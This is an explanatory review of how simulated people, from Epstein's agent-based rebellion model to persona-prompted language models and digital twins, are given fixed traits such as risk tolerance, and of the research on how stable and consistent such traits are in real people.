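# Fixed personal traits such as risk tolerance in simulated human agents, and their value for predicting behaviour

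## What does it mean to give a simulated person a fixed trait?

A simulated person is a computer program that stands in for a human being in a study. Economists use simulated investors to study how stock prices move, political scientists use simulated citizens to study how unrest spreads, and market researchers use simulated customers to test questions before paying real people to answer them. Many simulated people have fixed traits, which the researcher sets at the start and does not change during the simulation. The standard example is risk tolerance, meaning how much chance of loss a person accepts for a possible gain. Its opposite is risk aversion. Using fixed traits to forecast behaviour makes sense only if real people have lasting traits that shape what they do.

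### Two kinds of simulated person

The older kind belongs to an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many agents follow set decision rules and interact. A well-known case is the model of rebellion that Epstein (2002) presented in *Modeling civil violence*. Each citizen in it has a level of hardship, H, and a level of risk aversion, R. Epstein measured neither in real people. The program draws both at random between 0 and 1, and R then stays the same for the agent's lifetime. All agents share one view of the government's legitimacy, L, and an agent's grievance is G = H(1 − L). Before rebelling, the agent estimates its chance of arrest, P, from the police and rebels it can see:

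P = 1 − exp(−k × C/A)

Here C is the number of police officers in view, and A is the number of rebels, including the agent itself. Epstein sets the constant k at 2.3, which makes P about 0.9 when one officer faces one rebel. The agent rebels if G − R × P is above a threshold, usually 0.1.

Two agents have the same grievance, 0.4, and each faces one officer alone. The agent with R = 0.2 has a result of 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 and rebels. The agent with R = 0.8 has a result of 0.4 − 0.72 = −0.32 and stays quiet. The trait is a number in a formula, so a reader can calculate its effect by hand.

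The newer kind of simulated person runs on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researcher writes a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should act as, and then gives the model questions or choices. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) began their prompt with "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual" and had three models from 2024 fill in an investor questionnaire from the brokerage Charles Schwab, 100 times each. They repeated this with "risk-neutral" and "risk-seeking". The average risk score was near 10 for the risk-averse persona, near 20 for the neutral one and between 34 and 39 for the risk-seeking one. The trait here is a single adjective, and its effect on the answers comes from whatever the model learned about how people use the word, rather than from a formula.

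An agent profile is everything about a person that the researcher writes into a simulated agent, as numbers or as text. It can be a single sentence or very long. The longest profiles belong to digital twins, which are language-model agents built from one real person's data to answer as that person would. To collect data for such twins, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions each, which took almost two and a half hours on average. Three of the questions measure risk aversion and four measure loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The others cover personality, reasoning ability, background and much else. When Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from these data, each profile was about 128,000 characters long. Such a profile represents risk tolerance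 through a few of the person's own answers, among hundreds of others.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) contrasts digital twins with coarser personas, for which the researcher supplies only a few facts such as age, sex and political party. A coarse persona represents a segment of the population. Researchers can combine twins into any segment, but they cannot break a coarse persona down into the individuals it covers.

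### Traits and states

A trait is an attribute on which people differ and keep roughly the same rank over years. A state is a temporary condition, such as fear or fatigue, that changes how a person acts. Both can affect the same behaviour. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with intelligence, one of the most stable psychological attributes known. People who score above others of their age tend to still do so decades later, yet lack of sleep can sharply lower anyone's performance without changing the underlying trait.

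A single measurement cannot separate a lasting trait from a temporary state. Someone who turns down a gamble in a survey may be a cautious person, or may have had bad news that morning, and a profile built from that one survey treats either one as permanent. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (2018), Schildberg-Hörisch proposes treating a person's risk preference as a distribution. Its mean is persistent, though not perfectly so, and the person's risk taking varies around that mean with emotion, stress and remaining self-control. Epstein's agents have no such variation, so their attitude to risk stays the same as their circumstances change.

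### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call a trait stable may mean that its level stays the same, that people keep their rank on it, or that a person behaves similarly in different situations. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

The level of risk tolerance changes with age. Schurer (2015), in *Lifecycle Patterns in the Socioeconomic Gradient of Risk Preferences*, used a large German household survey in which people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 ("not at all willing") to 10 ("very willing"). The average rating fell by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) between late adolescence and age 40.

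People may or may not keep their rank during such a fall. Suppose three people answer the same 0-to-10 question at 25 and again at 35. The last column shows other answers they might have given at 35.

| | At 25 | At 35 | At 35, other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Boris | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 5.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

In the middle column, everybody has become more cautious, but Anna still accepts the most risk and Carla the least. The test–retest correlation (the correlation between the same people's scores on the same measure at two times) is 0.97, close to its maximum of 1. A psychologist would call this a very stable trait. Mata and colleagues use "stable" in this sense when they report that self-rated risk preference is only slightly less stable over ten years than the major personality traits.

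The last column shows the reverse. The group has the same three scores as before, so its average and spread are unchanged, but Anna has gone from the boldest to the most cautious and the correlation is −0.5. Real data can show a milder version of this. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, followed a panel of people over three waves between 2013 and 2015 and found that all six measures were remarkably steady for the group as a whole, while individuals changed significantly. A steady survey average therefore does not justify giving each person a fixed score.

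An unchanging number in a profile fixes the level of a trait, while the psychological definition requires only that people's ranking relative to one another stays stable. The difference hardly matters in a simulation of a few weeks. But a simulation that follows the same agents from age 20 to 40 ends with middle-aged people who have the risk tolerance of 20-year-olds, even if it ranks them correctly.

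An agent with a fixed trait can still behave differently in different situations. Epstein's cautious agent, which stayed quiet when alone with an officer, will rebel in a crowd. Its risk aversion is still R = 0.8, but with ten rebels in view, counting itself, and one officer, its estimated chance of arrest drops to about 0.21. The sum becomes 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24, well over the threshold.

A harder case is when two choices are similarly dangerous but belong to different areas of life. Someone may climb mountains at weekends and keep all their savings in a bank account. The profile needs only one number if a general trait governs both choices, but several if people have separate attitudes to financial, physical and social risks. Mata and colleagues report evidence for a mixture, in which a general factor accounts for somewhat more than half of the systematic variation between people. Psychologists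 also usually take risk to involve possible harm, as in drug use or crime, whereas economists more often mean variability in returns, which they study with choices between lotteries. A score from a lottery task and a score from a questionnaire about dangerous hobbies may therefore both be labelled "risk tolerance" in a profile.

### What a simulation can try to predict

A financial adviser who simulates a client wants that client's exact answer. A company deciding whom to approach first with a risky product only needs to rank people by how willing they are to buy it. A regulator estimating how many households would sell their shares in a crash needs the distribution of behaviour in the group, meaning its average and how widely people differ, rather than a prediction for each household.

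Researchers score these targets separately. For exact answers, Peng and colleagues take the average distance between the real and predicted answers, divide it by the range of the scale and subtract the result from 1. A miss of one point on a 1-to-7 scale gives an accuracy of 0.83. For ranking, they use the individual-level correlation, which is the correlation across people between predicted and real answers to one question. For the group, they compare the averages and standard deviations of the predicted and real answers.

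Peng and colleagues give an example of how the scores can diverge. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations given only their backgrounds might answer 3 for both, while simulations given full profiles might answer 3 and 5. The table adds a third possibility, in which the simulations reverse the two real answers and give 4 and 2.

| Predicted answers (real: 2 and 4) | Average miss | Ranking | Group |
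|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 point | none | right average, no spread |
| 3 and 5 | 1 point | right | average too high, right spread |
| 4 and 2 | 2 points | reversed | exactly right |

The full profiles are no more accurate than guessing 3, but they rank the two people correctly. The swapped answers match the group's distribution exactly but are useless for predicting either individual. Peng and colleagues found the first pattern in real data on the same question, where full profiles raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

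High accuracy is the easiest of these results to misread, because a program can achieve it without distinguishing between people. On many questions most people answer near the middle, so a program that gives everyone the average answer will rarely be far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports this problem with personality questionnaires. In many of the set-ups tested, the models' predictions stayed close to how people score in general, so a low average error did not show that they reflected the individual.

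How a researcher fills the profile also limits which targets a simulation can be tested against. Agents in Epstein's model get their risk aversion from a random draw and don't represent real people, so the model can't be tested on any individual's answers. Epstein looks instead for patterns in the whole population, such as long quiet periods broken by sudden outbursts. A digital twin represents a real person, so it can be tested against all three targets.

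### Why modellers hold traits fixed

Economists treated preferences as constant long before language models existed. In the classic defence of this assumption, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". On this view, there is no more reason to argue about tastes than about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

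Stigler and Becker assumed constant tastes for a methodological reason. An economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has nothing further to say, whereas one who assumes constant tastes must keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. For example, if a person listens to more good music every year, Stigler and Becker attribute this to practice rather than a growing taste for music. Practice has made the listener better at appreciating music, so each hour of listening yields more appreciation, and the effective price of that appreciation has fallen. They accepted that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by the explanations it produced.

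Stigler and Becker assumed in 1977 that tastes are constant and alike among people. This was not a finding about individual psychology, and later economists have been somewhat cautious about it. Schurer remarks that assuming constant preferences across time and areas of life simplifies the mathematics, but that such preferences are unlikely in practice. Schildberg-Hörisch concludes that risk preferences are persistent and moderately stable, but not perfectly stable as standard theory assumes. A simulated person with a fixed trait keeps only the assumption that tastes are constant, because a personal trait has to vary between people.

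Modellers also give agents fixed traits for practical reasons, such as keeping the agents distinct. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a stock market in which a language model interprets the news once for each of three types of investor and passes the same interpretation to every investor of that type. Without another difference between them, investors of the same type with the same cash and shares would all place the same order. Each investor therefore also has a personal risk parameter, drawn between 0.04 and 0.12, and a higher value makes the investor trade less on the same news.

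Fixed traits also make runs easier to compare. Epstein runs the rebellion model once with the government losing legitimacy gradually and once with a smaller loss in a single jump. Risk aversion is drawn from the same range in both runs and stays fixed throughout, so a consistent difference in unrest must come from how legitimacy was lost. If agents also grew bolder or more timid during a run, it would be hard to separate the effect of that change from the effect of losing legitimacy.

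A simulation that fixes a trait cannot show that trait changing, even where a change is likely. Schurer cites work by the economists Malmendier and Nagel, who found that people who had lived through years of low stock returns reported less willingness to take financial risks. A simulated investor with a fixed risk parameter is as willing to take risks after a crash as before it, so any later caution has to come from the news or from having less money left.

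## Is risk tolerance a stable trait in real people?

When people rate their own willingness to take risks, their ranking relative to one another stays roughly the same over years, though it shifts more than it would if risk tolerance were fixed. Their choices in lottery tasks are much less consistent over time, and the people who score as bold or cautious in these tasks are often not the ones who rate themselves that way. Anyone who gives a simulated agent a fixed risk tolerance therefore has to choose which measure to rely on.

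### Three ways to measure it

The simplest way to measure risk tolerance is to ask people to rate themselves. In an example from *Measuring Risk Preference* (Bagaïni, 2023), people rate the statement "I like risk" from 1 ("Not like me at all") to 4 ("Very much like me"). Other self-ratings cover one area of life, such as driving or investing.

A frequency report asks how often people do something risky, for example how many units of alcohol they drink in an average week.

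A task presents people with choices, often for real money. For example, they might accept or refuse a 50–50 chance of winning $20 or losing $5. Researchers combine a series of such choices into a score. Some tasks resemble games. In one, players pump up a balloon on a screen and earn more with every pump, but lose the money if it bursts. The score is the average number of pumps.

Economists have mostly measured risk tolerance with tasks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, sum up the reasoning as "talk is cheap", meaning that only choices with money at stake reveal what a person prefers, because a self-rating has no financial consequences. Tasks also give everyone the same opportunity to take a risk, which real life does not. For example, someone without a car cannot drive recklessly, so how often people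 report doing so depends on car ownership as well as risk tolerance.

### How steady the scores are

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods. It uses data from 33 long-running surveys that question the same people repeatedly, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. The data yielded 74,264 test–retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years.

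A low test–retest correlation can come from random error in the score, in which case people would answer differently even on the same afternoon, or from real change in the people tested. A single correlation is not enough to tell which, so researchers compare correlations over many intervals. Random error lowers all of them equally, while real change lowers those over longer intervals more.

Bagaïni and colleagues separate the two with a formula that the psychologists Anusic and Schimmack introduced in 2016:

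r = rel × (change × (stabch^t − 1) + 1)

Here r is the predicted test–retest correlation after t years, and the other three terms describe the measure:

- *rel* is its reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error.
- *change* is the share of those reliable differences that comes from factors that can change over time.
- *stabch*, the stability of change, describes how well the changeable part lasts from one year to the next. At 1 it never fades, and at 0 it is gone within a year.

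When t is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the correlation equals the reliability. As the years pass, stabch^t shrinks towards 0 and the correlation falls towards its lower limit, rel × (1 − change), which represents the permanent part of the trait.

The average reliability of self-ratings was 0.61. Suppose, purely for illustration, that change is 0.4 and stabch is 0.8. The predicted correlation after one year is

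0.61 × (0.4 × (0.8 − 1) + 1) = 0.61 × 0.92 = 0.56

and after ten years, when 0.8^10 is about 0.107, it is

0.61 × (0.4 × (0.107 − 1) + 1) = 0.61 × 0.643 = 0.39

In this example, random error lowers the correlation more than a decade of change does. Error reduces it from 1 to 0.61 before any time has passed, and ten years of change then reduce it to 0.39. Little further decline would follow, because the floor is 0.37. For comparison, Bagaïni cites work by Josef and colleagues that put the stability of self-ratings between 0.4 and 0.5 in a German survey spanning ten years.

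Frequency reports had an average reliability of 0.60, almost the same as self-ratings. Tasks reached only 0.25. The patterns of change looked similar for all three methods, so the same illustrative values can serve for each:

| Method | Reliability | Predicted correlation after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Frequency reports | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
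| Tasks | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Task scores are therefore unstable mainly because they are noisy. About three quarters of the differences between people's scores on an average task are random, and there is no sign that the remaining quarter changes unusually fast. "Random" here includes the effects of short-lived states, such as a bad mood on the day, because researchers who repeat a survey after a year can't distinguish them from slips of the pen.

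A reliability of 0.25 is very low for a psychological measure. In the same analysis, even questionnaires about people's moods and feelings were more reliable. The low figure is also surprising because most tasks combine many choices while most self-ratings consist of one question, and longer measures are usually more reliable. Bagaïni's explanation is that experimenters design tasks to make people react to a change in the experiment, such as different odds. A task that does this well may draw much the same reaction from everyone, leaving few differences between people to measure.

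The gap between self-ratings and tasks is more certain than the exact figures. The plausible ranges, 0.17 to 0.34 for tasks and 0.52 to 0.70 for self-ratings, do not overlap. The range for frequency reports is much wider, from 0.42 to 0.78. An earlier version of the analysis, in Bagaïni's dissertation, used fewer surveys and gave 0.51 for self-ratings, 0.47 for frequency reports and 0.30 for tasks. Long-term stability is least well known for tasks, which supplied only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations, mostly over shorter intervals.

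Some tasks give much more stable scores than the average task. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) found that scores on two choice tasks were highly reliable and very stable over time. However, *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* found in a laboratory experiment that scores were stable for the group but not for individuals. A modeller who wants to use task scores for individuals needs retest data for that task.

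### Differences by area of life and by age

The reliability of frequency reports depends heavily on the activity. It was 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for what Bagaïni and colleagues call ethical risks, such as violence and delinquency. The reliability of self-ratings varied much less, from 0.52 for work to 0.66 for recreation. For tasks, reliability ranged from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment.

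The figure for smoking is weak evidence of a lasting taste for risk. People who smoke heavily one year tend to smoke heavily the next, but addiction would produce that pattern even if their attitude to risk had changed. Bagaïni and colleagues point out more generally that people's reports of how often they take a risk also reflect addiction and opportunity.

The test–retest correlations of self-rated risk tolerance are highest in middle age and lower among the young and the old. Reports of smoking, drinking and drug use follow the same pattern, but the correlations for tasks show no clear link with age. Stability is similar in men and women. A fixed self-rating is therefore a safer assumption for a simulated 45-year-old than for a simulated 20-year-old, because 20-year-olds' rankings relative to one another change more over time.

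The survey the data came from accounted for 18.8% of the variation in test–retest correlations, more than the area of life (13.5%) or the choice between self-ratings, frequency reports and tasks (4.2%). Differences in the quality of data collection may be one reason. A stability figure from a single survey may therefore not apply to another population.

### Do the measures agree?

A measure of risk tolerance can give stable results over time and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers therefore also examine convergent validity, the extent to which different measures of the same supposed trait rank people similarly.

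Different measures of risk tolerance agree poorly with each other. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across 65,432 correlations between pairs of measures. If people are divided into a bold half and a cautious half on each of two measures, and the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 means that about 55% of people land in the same half both times, compared with 50% by chance.

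An earlier, purpose-built study by Frey and colleagues found weak agreement. In a day-long session, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin completed 39 measures: 22 from self-rating questionnaires, 8 from frequency reports and 9 from tasks. The table compares the average correlations in this study with those in the study by Bagaïni and colleagues.

| Pair of measures | Bagaïni and colleagues | Frey and colleagues |
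|---|---|---|
| Two self-ratings | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Two frequency reports | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Two tasks | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-rating and task | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Self-rating and frequency report | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Frequency report and task | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Self-ratings agree best with one another in both studies, and every correlation between different methods is 0.15 or lower. Self-ratings may agree less in the study by Frey and colleagues partly because its questionnaires included scales for impulsiveness and sensation seeking as well as direct questions about risk.

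Frey and colleagues also ranked all 1,507 people on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. If the measures agreed, the boldest people would have an average rank near 1 and the most cautious near 1,507, whereas with no agreement at all, nearly everyone would be near the middle. The average ranks from the tasks were almost exactly what random ranking would produce. Those from the self-ratings were about midway between random and perfectly consistent.

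### One trait, several, or none

Frey and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a general trait of risk tolerance exists. They fitted a statistical model in which one general factor, R, can influence every measure, while seven narrower factors account for what only some of the measures share. The approach comes from intelligence research, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so a general factor accounts for about half of the differences in scores. R mainly reflected the self-ratings, but also reports of real risky activities such as smoking. When 109 of the participants repeated the session after six months, their standing on R had hardly changed.

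A general factor can exist even when single measures correlate weakly, because errors cancel out when many measures are combined. By a standard formula, the average of 22 measures that correlate at 0.20 has a reliability of about 0.85, provided that they have only one trait in common. The same formula gives 0.44 for nine tasks that correlate at 0.08. So R may well be a stable trait even though no single question measures it precisely. But six months is a short period for testing stability, and the evidence for R comes mostly from self-reports, so a consistent self-image could produce part of it.

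Other researchers doubt that people have a ready-made preference to measure. They think people construct a preference when asked a question, and construct a different one when the question changes. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, trace this position to psychologists such as Slovic and Tversky. The poor agreement between tasks fits this view well. Besides Frey and colleagues, Bagaïni cites Pedroni and colleagues (2017), who also found low correlations between common measures of risk preference.

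If R is real, a fixed number in an agent's profile is an imperfect estimate of something the person carries from one situation to the next. If people instead construct preferences on the spot, the number reflects how they responded to one procedure, and there is little reason to expect it to apply to another.

### Is it only noise?

Defenders of a single stable preference can point out that two noisy measures of the same trait will correlate weakly even if the trait is real, and that the tasks used to measure risk tolerance are very noisy.

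Bagaïni and colleagues tested whether noise explains why measures of risk tolerance disagree. If it did, pairs of reliable measures should agree much better than pairs of unreliable ones, but reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life accounted for 11.2%, and whether they used the same method accounted for 7.5%.

This result counts against noise as the general explanation, but it is weaker evidence about tasks, because only 262 of the 5,149 averaged correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues calculated from their data compare one task with another.

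If two measures captured the same trait and differed only through random error, their correlation would equal the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A rough estimate for two tasks of average reliability is √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25. The actual correlation between tasks in the surveys was 0.20, so noise could explain most of the disagreement there. Nearly all of those tasks involved money. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.08, well below 0.25, among more varied tasks that included a balloon game, a card game and a traffic test as well as lotteries. Lottery tasks may measure a shared preference badly, while the games may measure something else.

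Noise explains much less of the gap between methods, so more careful measurement alone would not make their scores interchangeable. If noise were the only problem, a self-rating and a task could correlate at √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39, but they actually correlate at 0.15. A self-rating and a frequency report could reach 0.60, but the actual figure is 0.06. Some pairs also cover different areas of life, such as a rating of financial risk and a count of cigarettes, which lowers their agreement further.

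A person might have several lasting attitudes to risk, each of which affects some measures and not others. The measures could then capture different things even if people do not construct their preferences on the spot. Economists already distinguish a few such attitudes. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, point to prudence and temperance, neither of which is captured by a single score for risk aversion. Prudence leads people to save more when their future income becomes less certain, and temperance makes people who already face one unavoidable risk reluctant to accept another.

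### Choices and valuations

O'Donoghue and colleagues looked for noise in a narrower setting, where both measurements concern the same lottery. A researcher can ask people to choose between a certain 14 and a 50% chance of 30, or ask them what certain amount they would value as much as the 50% chance of 30. Anyone who names less than 14 apparently prefers the certain 14. In 70–80% of the experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues collected, more people preferred the safe option when choosing than when naming a value. Believers in constructed preferences have long cited this pattern as evidence for their view.

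O'Donoghue and colleagues show that people with perfectly stable preferences can also seem more cautious under one method than another. Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers the certain 14 to the gamble. If they make few mistakes when choosing between the two, 90% might choose the 14. If naming a value for the gamble is harder and they make more mistakes, perhaps only 55% would name less than 14. The group looks much more cautious when choosing, although nobody's preference has changed. Stable preferences require only that each person favours the safe option more than half the time under both methods, or less than half the time under both.

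By this looser standard, 80–90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. This is only weak evidence for the noise explanation, because so many combinations of percentages pass the test. For some experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues had both choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more demanding test. They divided these data into 84 groups and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them.

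The direction of the deviations varied with the lottery. When people compared a guaranteed amount with a lottery that had two possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious when choosing than when naming a value, but with three possible outcomes the pattern tended to reverse. So no simple correction, such as always adding a little risk aversion to the valuations, would make the two methods agree.

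The stricter test also assumes that both preferences and errors follow bell curves. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that a rejection could mean that this assumption is wrong rather than that preferences are unstable. Their results still make it hard to argue that random error alone explains people's inconsistent answers, even to two questions about the same lottery.

### Choosing one number

A modeller who can give each agent only one number for risk tolerance should usually base it on self-ratings. A single self-rating question distinguishes between people more than twice as reliably as the average task, and an average over several questions is more reliable still. A later section covers how well these scores predict real behaviour.

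The question used to measure risk tolerance should also match the behaviour being simulated. Simulated investors need a rating of willingness to take financial risks, and simulated drivers need one for risks on the road. A general rating is a reasonable compromise for agents that act in several areas of life, because there is some evidence for a general factor in risk tolerance. However, it will be inaccurate for people whose risk tolerance differs widely between areas, such as a mountaineer who keeps all their savings in the bank.

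The age of the score also matters. In the worked example, a self-rating correlates at 0.56 with the same person's rating a year later and at 0.39 after ten years. A recent score is therefore adequate for a simulation of a few weeks. A ten-year-old survey is a much poorer guide to who is bold today, especially if the respondents were young when they answered.

Tasks still have the advantage that researchers can use lottery choices to calculate the risk-aversion parameter that many economic models need, whereas a self-rating of 7 out of 10 has no fixed meaning in a model's formula. Task scores are steadier for groups than for individuals, so a modeller can use them to set the average level of risk aversion and use self-ratings to decide which agents lie above or below it. Even the average depends on the procedure, as the comparison of choices and valuations shows, so the task should resemble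 the decisions the agents will face.

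## Which other human attributes last, and what changes them?

Besides risk tolerance, agent profiles usually include other attributes, which may be a person's reasoning ability, personality, patience, generosity, political views and satisfaction with life. People's rank relative to others is most stable for cognitive ability, followed by personality. How stable patience, generosity and risk tolerance appear depends heavily on how they are measured. Satisfaction with life changes more than personality, and a passing mood is a state rather than a trait.

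### How the attributes rank

*The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,288 test–retest correlations from 205 studies with 87,408 participants. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) did the same for personality with 152 studies. Psychologists now mostly describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a lasting tendency towards distress).

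Individual studies of patience and generosity are smaller. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger gave people at a tax-assistance centre in Boston 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner. They compared the answers of 203 people who took part in two consecutive years. They used the choices to calculate each person's monthly discount factor, which is the fraction of a payment's value that the person still places on it if it arrives a month later. Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, used a Dutch household survey in which people rated ten statements about planning for the future and six about financial risk.

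In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) followed American online workers for four years, starting with 1,009. Their main measure was six decisions about dividing money between oneself and a stranger. They also used two single-choice games. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points and the other has to accept the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide separately whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse.

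| Attribute | Measure | Interval | Test–retest correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | Tests, at age 20 | 5 years | 0.76 | Breit and colleagues |
| Personality | Questionnaires, at ages 50–70 | 6.7 years | 0.74 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Personality | Questionnaires, at age 30 | 6.7 years | 0.64 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Financial risk aversion | Six statements | 1 year | 0.70 | Salamanca |
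| Patience | Ten statements | 1 year | 0.65 | Salamanca |
| Generosity | Six decisions | 4 years | 0.58 | Frei and colleagues |
| Generosity | Dictator game | 2 years | 0.45 | Frei and colleagues |
| Cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma | 2 years | 0.33 | Frei and colleagues |
| Patience | Discount factor from 22 choices | 1 year | 0.25 | Meier and Sprenger |

The order is only approximate because the correlations cover different intervals. A correlation of 0.65 for patience after one year is weaker evidence of stability than 0.64 for personality after almost seven years.

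Differences in cognitive ability can last a lifetime. Breit and colleagues cite Scottish surveys in which scores at age 11 correlated at 0.67 with scores 59 years later, and at 0.54 after 79 years. Preschool children's scores predict later ability much less well.

People's personality scores also tend to keep the same rank relative to other people's, but researchers disagree about when this stability peaks. Roberts and DelVecchio found that it kept rising until about age 50. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which analysed newer studies with 178,503 participants, found little increase after age 25. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (2022), Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues found that it rises and then falls in later life. Average scores change too, and emotional stability in particular increases throughout life.

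Most of the early research followed white, middle-class people, but *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 among 1,110 Mexican-origin adults followed for up to 12 years. Little of the original ranking remains over a much longer period. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) reports an average correlation of 0.23 between adolescence and 50 years later.

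*Personality over Time* (Replication Index, 2021) quotes Roberts and DelVecchio's average retest correlation of 0.49 for personality over ten years. This is close to the 0.4 to 0.5 for self-rated risk tolerance in the German survey.

The measured stability of patience and generosity depends on the task. In Boston, discount factors correlated at only 0.25 over time, although the underlying choices correlated at 0.46 and the pattern for the whole group hardly changed. Other tasks measure patience much more reliably. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites work by Kirby and colleagues in which patience scores had a reliability of 0.71 over a year. In the study by Frei and colleagues, people were fairly consistent over four years about whether to consider the other person at all (0.55 on the clearest such decision), but not about how far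 to go, such as whether to share fairly or sacrifice their own earnings (0.24).

Questionnaires may also have an advantage over experiments for social preferences. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Their survey answers about social preferences were quite stable, but experimental measures of their risk, time and social preferences were not. However, *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* found that people in Vietnam who gave more in one experiment also tended to give more in others between 2005 and 2011, in widely differing settings.

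Life satisfaction, self-esteem and affect (how people generally feel) are less stable than personality. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, used the formula that Bagaïni and colleagues later applied to risk tolerance. They found that permanent influences accounted for 83% of the reliable differences between people in personality, but only 44–58% in the other three. Scores for affect were also less reliable, because people's mood on the day influences how they describe their feelings in general. A profile can reasonably include someone's usual cheerfulness, but not their mood during the survey.

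Political attitudes have the least certain place in the ranking. Replication Index describes a 1941 analysis in which the psychologist Mason Crook ranked attitudes as less stable than personality, and personality as less stable than ability, but he had little data on attitudes. Broad values differ from political attitudes and can last about as long as personality. Kelly, another psychologist, followed engaged couples from the 1930s for 20 years and found correlations of 0.60 for religious values, 0.32 for social values and 0.45 for sociability, a personality trait. A modeller who wants to hold a political attitude constant therefore needs retest data for that attitude.

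### Correcting for random error

All the correlations in the table include random error, so they understate how long the traits themselves last. Replication Index uses Kelly's data to show how to separate error from change. Scores for religious values correlated at 0.75 after one year and 0.60 after 20. If the trait keeps a share *s* of its stability each year, then

0.75 = reliability × s

0.60 = reliability × s^20

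Dividing the second equation by the first gives s^19 = 0.80, so s is 0.988 and the reliability is 0.76. Without measurement error, the correlation after ten years would be 0.988^10 = 0.89. In this version of the model, which has no permanent part, the correlation would eventually fall to zero, and early scores would no longer help predict later ones.

The same method gives a stability for personality of 0.98 over one year and 0.82 over ten years, compared with the uncorrected 0.49. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) found similar stability in an American survey, after using a statistical model of the questionnaire to remove part of the error. The Big Five traits correlated at 0.78 to 0.90 over about ten years and 0.72 to 0.85 over 20.

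A modeller needs both the corrected and the uncorrected figures. The corrected figure describes how long a trait lasts, while the uncorrected one describes how well a stored score will match a new score. The uncorrected figure is still needed because correcting a correlation does not remove the error from any individual's score.

### Is patience more stable than risk aversion?

Salamanca concluded from the Dutch survey that patience is stable over time but risk aversion is not. Salamanca modelled each year's true preference as α times the previous year's, plus the influence of characteristics such as age and income, plus a random shock. If α is 1, the preference carries over fully from year to year. To remove measurement error, Salamanca used scores from two years earlier to estimate the reliable part of the previous year's score.

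The estimated year-to-year correlation, α, was 0.966 for risk aversion and 0.985 for patience. Over ten years, these values imply correlations of about 0.71 and 0.86. A standard test rejected perfect stability for risk aversion but not for patience.

This is weak evidence that patience lasts longer. The patience estimate is less precise than the one for risk aversion because it comes from 1,473 people rather than 2,964. Its standard error is 0.019, compared with 0.010, and chance could easily produce the 0.019 difference between the two estimates. Salamanca also rejected perfect stability for both traits in two stricter tests. When Salamanca instead corrected for error by comparing two halves of each questionnaire, α was higher for risk aversion (0.81) than for patience (0.73). Salamanca considers these lower figures less trustworthy, because a person's mood on the day can affect both halves.

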